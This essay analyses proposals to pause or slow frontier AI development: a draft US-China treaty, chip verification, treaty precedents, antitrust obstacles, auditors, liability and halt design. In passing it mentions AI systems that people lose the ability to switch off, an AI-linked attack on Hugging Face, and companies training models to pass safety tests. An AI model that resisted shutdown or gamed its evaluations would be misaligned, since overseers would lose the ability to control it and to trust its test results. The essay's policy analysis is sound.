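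A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would keep the chip registers and coordinate inspections. It would answer to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Both countries would also run their own verification and receive everything the technical body learns. Any training run in the monitored range would need prior written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

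The draft allows inspections of suspected secret sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 a year in each country. But the council has to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory, and the draft gives the other no way to force one. Refusing would look suspicious, and the other country could still use its intelligence agencies to investigate.

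### What happens to countries that stay out?

Scher and colleagues accept the objection that a halt would fail if only careful actors took part. They estimate that even if the United States and China both stopped, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Their draft therefore gives other countries reasons to join. Members could own AI chips under supervision, while the coalition would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to anyone else. Before leaving, a member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

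If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its systems, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression if it was proportionate and aimed only at the AI project. The country under attack might not have agreed to that rule, and could reasonably see the attack as an act of war.

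These threats might deter a small country that depends on imported chips. They are much less believable against the United States or China, since both have nuclear weapons and China can make some chips itself. The draft provides a way to enforce a decision that both governments support, but no good way to respond if one of them changes its mind.

### The costs its authors admit

The draft lists several drawbacks. The world would give up benefits from more capable AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and companies and financial markets would suffer. Inspectors might leak secrets, and some of the machinery could help an authoritarian government. The draft justifies these drawbacks by its estimate that racing to superintelligence carries at least a 10% risk of human extinction, and probably much more. Somebody who put the risk at 0.1% could agree with all the draft's claims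 about verification and still reject the treaty.

Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that this could change, and it probably has. The draft mostly leaves people free to run existing models because the AI of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. METR has since found that AI probably accounts for most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. Today's models could therefore do some of the research that the draft bans, even in a data centre that trains no new ones. Inspectors would need to know what the models were working on as well as whether anyone was training a new one, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive controls.

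### Better algorithms need fewer chips

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given capability threefold each year. To keep the same control over what people can build, an agency that watched every group of more than 16 H100 chips would have to watch groups of about five after one year and two after two years. After three years it would have to watch single chips. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

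The draft responds by banning research. Without new algorithms, the 16-chip limit would stay meaningful for much longer. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. This is less far-fetched than it sounds because there are few leading experts. If some research continues despite the ban, the head of the technical body can immediately lower the limits for up to 30 days, or for longer if neither the United States nor China objects.

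The research ban is the weakest part of the plan. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might work on a new approach without anybody noticing. The number of experts also matters less as AI does more of the research, because inspectors have fewer people to interview. A partial ban would still help. If it cut the rate of improvement from threefold a year to 1.5-fold, inspectors would not need to watch single chips for about seven years, instead of less than three.

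### Would inspections expose secrets?

Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. It also thinks the United States has no incentive to accept international limits, because it can regulate its companies at home if it wants to. The draft requires anyone planning a monitored training run to show the technical body all the code and data, and to provide copies of the model on request.

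The draft includes some protections. Officials could examine data on site under supervision, inspectors could not remove storage devices, and military or intelligence facilities could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring. The last concession creates a problem, because a government would most likely put a secret project at a military site.

Chatham House's judgement may be too absolute. Several of China's leading developers publish their models' weights, and their training methods and data are more sensitive. Counting chips or measuring the traffic between them would reveal much less than meeting all of the draft's demands. China might accept those checks and refuse the rest. They would be enough to verify a halt in very large training runs, but not a ban on research.

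### Who would enforce it?

No existing international body could do this work. Chatham House writes that most of them lack the means to constrain governments or the AI industry. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but it generally can't overrule a country on technology. It also works by consensus, which tends to reduce a text to what the least willing member will accept. It has had to cut spending as well. The United States has left the World Health Organization and several international agreements. Few countries outside the EU have copied the EU's AI Act.

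Limited funding is another weakness. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on infrastructure in 2026, while the EU set aside about €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since an inspector doesn't need to spend as much as the company it inspects. But BIS shows that enforcement can suffer when an agency is small and its political leaders are undecided.

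Scher and colleagues would bypass the existing bodies by creating a new organisation, funded by the United States and China, that would need only those two countries' agreement for most decisions. This avoids having 190 governments bargain over every clause, but the organisation would have no independent power over its two main members. Chatham House expects serious international governance to come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is worse than cooperating. Scher and colleagues partly agree, which is why they have written the text in advance. They also suggest starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines and notice of large training runs. The US-Chinese incident channel of September 2026 resembles such a hotline.

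An agreement signed after an irreversible disaster would be useless, and after a milder crisis governments would still have to build an inspectorate from scratch. They can do much of the preparation without a treaty, such as counting chips and testing tamper-proof hardware, and this work would also be useful for export controls.

### The power of the enforcer

An agency that tracks chips, approves training runs and questions researchers could abuse its position. The two governments behind it could use inspections to steal industrial secrets or stop a third country from developing a competing industry. They could also accuse an enemy of building superintelligence as a pretext for an attack. Belrose, Barnett and Hodak feared that enforcing a long pause would lead to something like a police state.

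Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research, and that few private individuals own more than 16 H100s. Their draft forbids members to use an attack for conquest or regime change, and requires a public statement of the attack's purpose and the conditions for ending it.

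The comparison with a superintelligent dictatorship is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence soon and think its makers could control it. The protections against misuse are also weaker than they appear. The Executive Council would review an attack, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently veto a finding against itself. A court or a group of smaller countries with the power to publish its own findings would be a better check, though the United States and China would be less likely to sign.

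How dangerous the agency becomes depends largely on how fast algorithms improve. As long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips, inspectors can stick to a limited number of large buildings and leave almost everyone alone. If better algorithms cut that to a few chips, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and say it would be morally undesirable even if it were.

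## Which arrangements work despite cheats and weak institutions?

Long before AI, governments faced both cheats and weak inspection bodies in each of their treaties on ozone, biological weapons and nuclear weapons, with very different results.

### Ozone: outsiders lost their customers

In 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out could have taken over the market, so the negotiators restricted trade. According to the original text in UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They would then list products containing them and stop importing those too. Each new member made staying out more expensive, because non-members lost another customer.

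Poorer countries received ten extra years and, from 1990, a fund through which richer members paid the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had agreed to create the fund.

The treaty also required little of weak governments. The WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes how trade in ozone-depleting chemicals requires import and export licences that customs offices can check at the border. Scientists anywhere can measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

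Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and its members have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The Antarctic ozone hole was the largest in a decade in 2026, but scientists quoted in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) blamed unusual weather. They estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still contained as much of the banned chemicals as it did in 2000.

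The treaty's main weakness now is its exemption for chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators allowed it because they expected this use to decline and only 0.5% of the chemicals to escape. Down To Earth reports that the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery by seven years.

### Biological weapons: nobody could check

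The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969. Three years later it joined the Soviet Union and many other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development and stockpiling. The convention has no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government expanded its programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

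Ken Alibek, a leader of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. He changed his mind only when he toured American sites in late 1991. So the lack of inspections hid the Soviet breach and also let Soviet scientists believe they were merely keeping up with the Americans.

This case supports the objection less than it first appears to. The United States kept its promise and the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale, yet the United States lost little power because it still had nuclear weapons. The Soviet programme endangered everybody, but it did not put the Soviet Union ahead. A secret lead in AI might be far more useful to a country that cheats.

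Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. Governments and companies now raise much the same objection to inspecting AI developers.

### Nuclear weapons: inspectors caught cheats but could not stop them all

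Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology, some assurance that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons either, and a vague promise of disarmament from the five countries that already had them.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since American alliances and pressure also mattered, for instance in South Korea and Taiwan. But the treaty's inspections gave countries that wanted to stop a way to prove they had. South Africa dismantled six bombs, joined the treaty in 1991 and let the IAEA examine its records.

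Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and they learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with stronger inspection rights, which countries can choose whether to accept. In North Korea, inspectors detected the breach in 1992, when their samples showed that the country had made more plutonium than it admitted, but other governments couldn't agree on a response that worked. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

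Detection and enforcement can therefore fail separately. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes a rule on surrendering chips that would make an exit like North Korea's harder.

### Which of these conditions does AI meet?

| | Ozone | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | A small number of chemical producers and their governments | Any country with skilled microbiologists | Countries able to make plutonium or enrich uranium | A handful of companies, mostly in two countries |
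| Substitutes | New chemicals that the same companies could sell | Other weapons | An ally's protection; civilian reactors | Today's models and specialised AI |
| Ability to check | High | Low, because a weapons laboratory looks like a vaccine plant | Good at declared sites, weaker elsewhere | Good for huge data centres, poor for algorithms |
| Reward for joining | Trade, and money for poorer members | Little beyond the ban itself | Technology and assurance about neighbours | None yet |
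| Result | Nearly complete phase-out | A massive secret breach | Few nuclear states, several breaches | |

AI governance's biggest advantage is that few parties would need to agree. An agreement between two governments and perhaps ten companies would cover almost all frontier development, at least while training needs thousands of chips that inspectors can count.

AI compares worst with CFCs on the availability of substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements. No frontier developer has a product that would become more valuable if everyone stopped building stronger models, except perhaps its existing models. Specialised systems for medicine or engineering would preserve some of the benefits, but investors have funded developers in the expectation of much more.

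Governments could change rewards more easily than any other condition. The United States already restricts China's access to chips it wants, but it uses these controls to stay ahead and hasn't offered to relax them in return for restraint. Like any penalty that the target can't end by cooperating, the controls give China no reason to cooperate.

Inspectors would also have less time to catch cheating on an AI treaty. Illegal CFC production went on for years but delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. A nuclear bomb programme takes years, so inspectors have several chances to notice it. A large training run takes weeks or months, and if its product were dangerous enough, one successful breach would be enough to make a treaty fail.

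### Agreements that start only when enough have joined

A careful actor can sign an agreement that binds nobody until enough others sign, which protects it from being the only one to comply. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

Suppose there are ten AI developers. Each one that slows down loses 4 but makes all ten safer, which is worth 1 to each of them, itself included. A developer that slows down alone is 3 worse off overall, while each would gain 6 if all ten slowed down. If an agreement takes effect once five have signed, each of the five gains 5 − 4 = 1. None of them wants to leave, because the agreement would lapse and they would lose that gain. But a sixth developer would stay out, because it gets 5 that way and would get only 2 by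 joining.

That assumes outsiders only enjoy the safety that others pay for. In AI they would also take customers and influence from the members. If each outsider costs each member 0.5, small agreements stop being worthwhile:

| Developers that join | Member's gain if outsiders only benefit | Member's gain if outsiders also take ground |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.5 |
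| 10 | 6 | 6 |

The threshold now has to be at least seven. The second half of the objection is correct about an agreement of five, but the threshold prevents that agreement from starting. In a stag hunt, where everybody would hold back if they were sure the others would too, this may be all the assurance they need.

When a treaty needs many ratifications to take effect, the last countries to ratify gain bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by countries with 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the treaty could hardly take effect without Russia, which ratified in 2004 after the EU had agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization. The 1996 nuclear test ban has a stricter rule, requiring 44 named countries to ratify, and nine of them still had not done so in 2025. But only India, Pakistan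 and North Korea had openly tested a weapon in the meantime, so an agreement can still influence behaviour even if it never takes effect.

For AI, a threshold would have to include both the United States and China, which would give each a veto. Someone must also confirm that the condition has been met and still holds. This need for confirmation is also the weak point of Anthropic's promises about competitors.

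### Clubs that penalise outsiders

In the example, a sixth developer stays out because joining would leave it 3 worse off. A penalty larger than 3 for staying out would make joining the better choice for it and for each remaining developer. The economist William Nordhaus used this principle in 2015 when he proposed a "climate club", whose members would put a tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, even small tariffs could keep a large group in the club.

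An AI club could withhold chips, cloud computing or access to its members' markets from those who refuse to cooperate. The EU's leverage over foreign developers already works this way. A club needs no world regulator, because each member only has to control its own borders. It also penalizes refusal rather than relying on everyone to cooperate.

The penalties work best on countries that could do little damage anyway. China makes some of its own chips, has a large home market and could retaliate. It may also see the club as an alliance against it. *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes the state-run China Daily calling Amodei's plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The Montreal Protocol offers a partial answer, since it let members trade with a non-member that could show it was obeying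 the rules. A club that treated China the same way would be harder to dismiss as containment. But the United States would have to be willing to sell chips to a rival that complied, and Amodei wants to keep the export controls.

### Coordinated pausing

Thresholds and clubs need governments. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, designed a scheme in 2023 that developers could run themselves:

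1. Developers or outside experts test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing or releasing similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model passes a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

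The scheme places little burden on developers until a model fails, and then a developer that reports a danger doesn't fall behind its competitors by doing so. This removes some of the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. But a developer that is already behind may now want to trigger a pause to catch up.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the risk under US competition law differs sharply between them:

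| Version | Who enforces the pause | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Low | Companies can ignore it |
| Contract between developers | The other developers | High | A company can pay the penalty and carry on |
| One auditor for all | The auditor | Lower, but real | Everyone must trust the auditor's judgement |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Largely disappears | A legislature must act first |

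Alaga and Schuett prefer the single auditor as the best compromise between what would be useful and what companies might accept. They think separate contracts with a third party might avoid the antitrust problem. Felstead is less hopeful, because one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

### Is it legal for competitors to slow down together?

The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. US courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including deals to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles. Felstead points out that commitments, notification, verification and penalties would make a pause effective, but each would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists.

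Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat a catastrophic risk differently, but a company would find out only after years of litigation, and could have to pay triple damages if it lost.

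Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the chief executives' public statements of support amounted to an agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable. The suit may well fail, because publicly agreeing that slower would be better falls well short of a contract to slow down. It still gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against such statements.

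Officials think the companies are exaggerating the problem. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that they didn't need a waiver to talk. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered a meeting to any lab with a concern.

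The two sides are partly talking about different things. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the officials' model is a 2014 cybersecurity statement about sharing technical information on threats. That statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Companies can probably warn each other about a dangerous capability, but the officials' assurances don't establish that they may all stop work because of it. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in October, AI companies were asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown.

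Two Republicans and two Democrats had already introduced a narrower bill in July 2026. It would protect companies that share information or jointly delay a model because of specified dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of the ability to switch an AI system off. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce those dangers. It would also have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay, and the department could ask a court to stop conduct that broke the law. The article's writers helped develop the proposal, so they are not neutral, but these conditions answer much of Ferguson's suspicion. The bill would permit restraint without requiring it, so a careless developer could decline to take part.

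### The framework that state legislators asked for

On 3 September 2026, five state legislators who had sponsored the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier labs to restrain themselves without waiting for Congress. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they asked the labs to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the labs would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The legislators wrote that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act, and that coordinated pacing was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

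It is unusual for lawmakers to concede that institutions are too slow and conclude that the companies must act in the meantime. Verification would also address the fear of cheating. But the one-page statement leaves open how fast is too fast, who would check, and what would happen to a lab that refused or broke its word. It also doesn't mention antitrust law, although a jointly negotiated limit is the kind that carries the most antitrust risk.

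State legislators could address that, because under a doctrine from the 1940s, federal antitrust law doesn't apply to private conduct that a state has clearly authorised and actively supervises. A letter is not enough, so a state would have to pass a law and employ people to supervise the conduct. It's also doubtful how far one state's authority would reach. The arrangement would again depend on the kind of office that California never created for SB 53.

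Later that month, the White House accord adopted the part about outside checks but not the part about pace. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. If each company chooses its own auditor and tests, rivals will learn little from the results about whether they can safely slow down.

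### Auditors whom the developer does not choose

Amodei compares the evaluators he wants inside AI companies to the supervisors governments place in banks. The comparison is loose, because bank supervisors work for the state and a bank can't dismiss them.

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece in The American Conservative, argues that the evaluators are too close to the companies. It says that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. It also objects to METR, which takes no money from AI companies, because one of its funders is an organisation that Karnofsky co-founded. METR's critical reviews of Anthropic weaken that second objection. A contract worth $200 million a year would give Accenture a more obvious reason to be lenient.

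There is good evidence that auditors can be made more honest even where the regulator is weak. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with the state's regulator. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they examined cut their pollution.

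AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and the White House accord could have included a request that they do so. A second measurement would settle less than it does when another inspector tests the same chimney, because two experts may honestly disagree about whether a model is safe. Repeat checks would work better for factual questions, such as whether a company ran a test or reported an incident, and a joint slowdown depends most on those questions.

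### Liability and insurance

Hanson would rely on liability, and Barnett would add compulsory insurance. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its AI causes, whether or not it broke any regulation. Nobody has to write a safety test in advance or hire inspectors. Victims bring the case, and a court can order the developer to hand over its documents.

Liability is also better than most rules at addressing the fear that careful developers will fall behind. Paperwork costs careful and careless developers about the same, but whoever causes the harm pays most of the damages. A foreign developer can also be sued if it has property or customers in the country.

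Liability fails as a deterrent when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point. A company that would have to pay in full saves $500 million on average, so it takes the precaution. A company worth $5 billion can't lose more than that, so it saves only $50 million on average, which is less than the precaution costs. Liability also couldn't be enforced after a disaster that killed everyone, because no court or plaintiff would remain.

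The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed raising the damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If each accident of a certain kind had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the court would add $1 billion to the damages each time, even if the actual harm was slight. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is the sort of case he has in mind, since it did little economic damage but worried almost everyone who studied it. However, a judge or jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more.

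Compulsory insurance would make companies pay before anything goes wrong, and an insurer could refuse to cover a reckless one. The US nuclear industry has had such a system since 1957. Its insurance and a shared industry fund cover roughly $16 billion, while Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion. Insurers would have even less evidence for estimating the risks of AI, so they would probably exclude the worst cases or guess at the risk.

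Court cases can also take years, by which time the developer may have replaced the model several times. Liability is most useful for frequent, moderate harms, where companies can learn from each judgment, and least useful for the disasters that motivate calls for a pause.

### Is a simple halt easier than detailed rules?

Some people who distrust regulators support a halt because it would leave regulators with less to judge. To enforce detailed rules, officials must decide whether a test measures the right thing, whether a safeguard is good enough and whether a company's report is true. Under a halt, they mainly need to know whether anyone is running a very large training job. Companies also have fewer definitions to dispute. The Decoder reports that Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement on pacing, hopes the tools for pacing won't become sprawling.

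Their opponents reply that a halt is the hardest rule to keep. Every developer loses a great deal from the first day, so all of them have a reason to lobby against it. A halt also only postpones the difficult judgement, because officials still have to decide when development is safe enough to resume.

A simple ban on commercial whaling worked better than detailed catch limits, but it was meant to be temporary and has never been lifted. The International Whaling Commission set detailed limits from the 1940s, and the Soviet fleet secretly killed almost 180,000 more whales than it reported. In 1982 the commission voted to stop all commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Catches fell steeply, although demand had been falling too and a few countries kept hunting. Members promised to review the ban by 1990, but they never agreed on the inspection scheme that would have let whaling resume. Japan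 gave up waiting and left the commission in 2019.

A halt can also end too suddenly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within two months exploded the largest bomb ever, so it had evidently prepared during the moratorium. AI developers could likewise use a pause to collect chips and ideas.

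A conditional pause, which begins only when a model fails an agreed test, is meant to avoid some of this. Nobody would have to give up anything today, and researchers would have stronger models to study by the time a pause began. More people might support it, since few would defend releasing a model that had just failed. But officials would need a good test from the start, and companies would have a strong incentive to train models to pass it.

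The legal speed limits that Amodei proposes would burden companies less than a halt, but they may be the hardest of these rules to enforce. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was so uncertain that, under a legal limit of double speed, the company could be well within the limit or far over it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists limits that would be easier to measure, such as a cap on the computing power used in a training run, but better algorithms would gradually make those limits obsolete.

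Whichever rule governments choose, they also have to decide whether it continues or expires if they can't agree. The whaling ban continues unless three-quarters of the voting members change it, so a minority can keep it in place. A halt on AI training could expire after a year unless members renewed it, which would address Barnett's fear that it might never end. But an agreement between the United States and China has only two members that matter. If both must agree to renew the halt, either can end it by doing nothing. Requiring both to agree to lift it would let either country keep it in force until the other withdraws.
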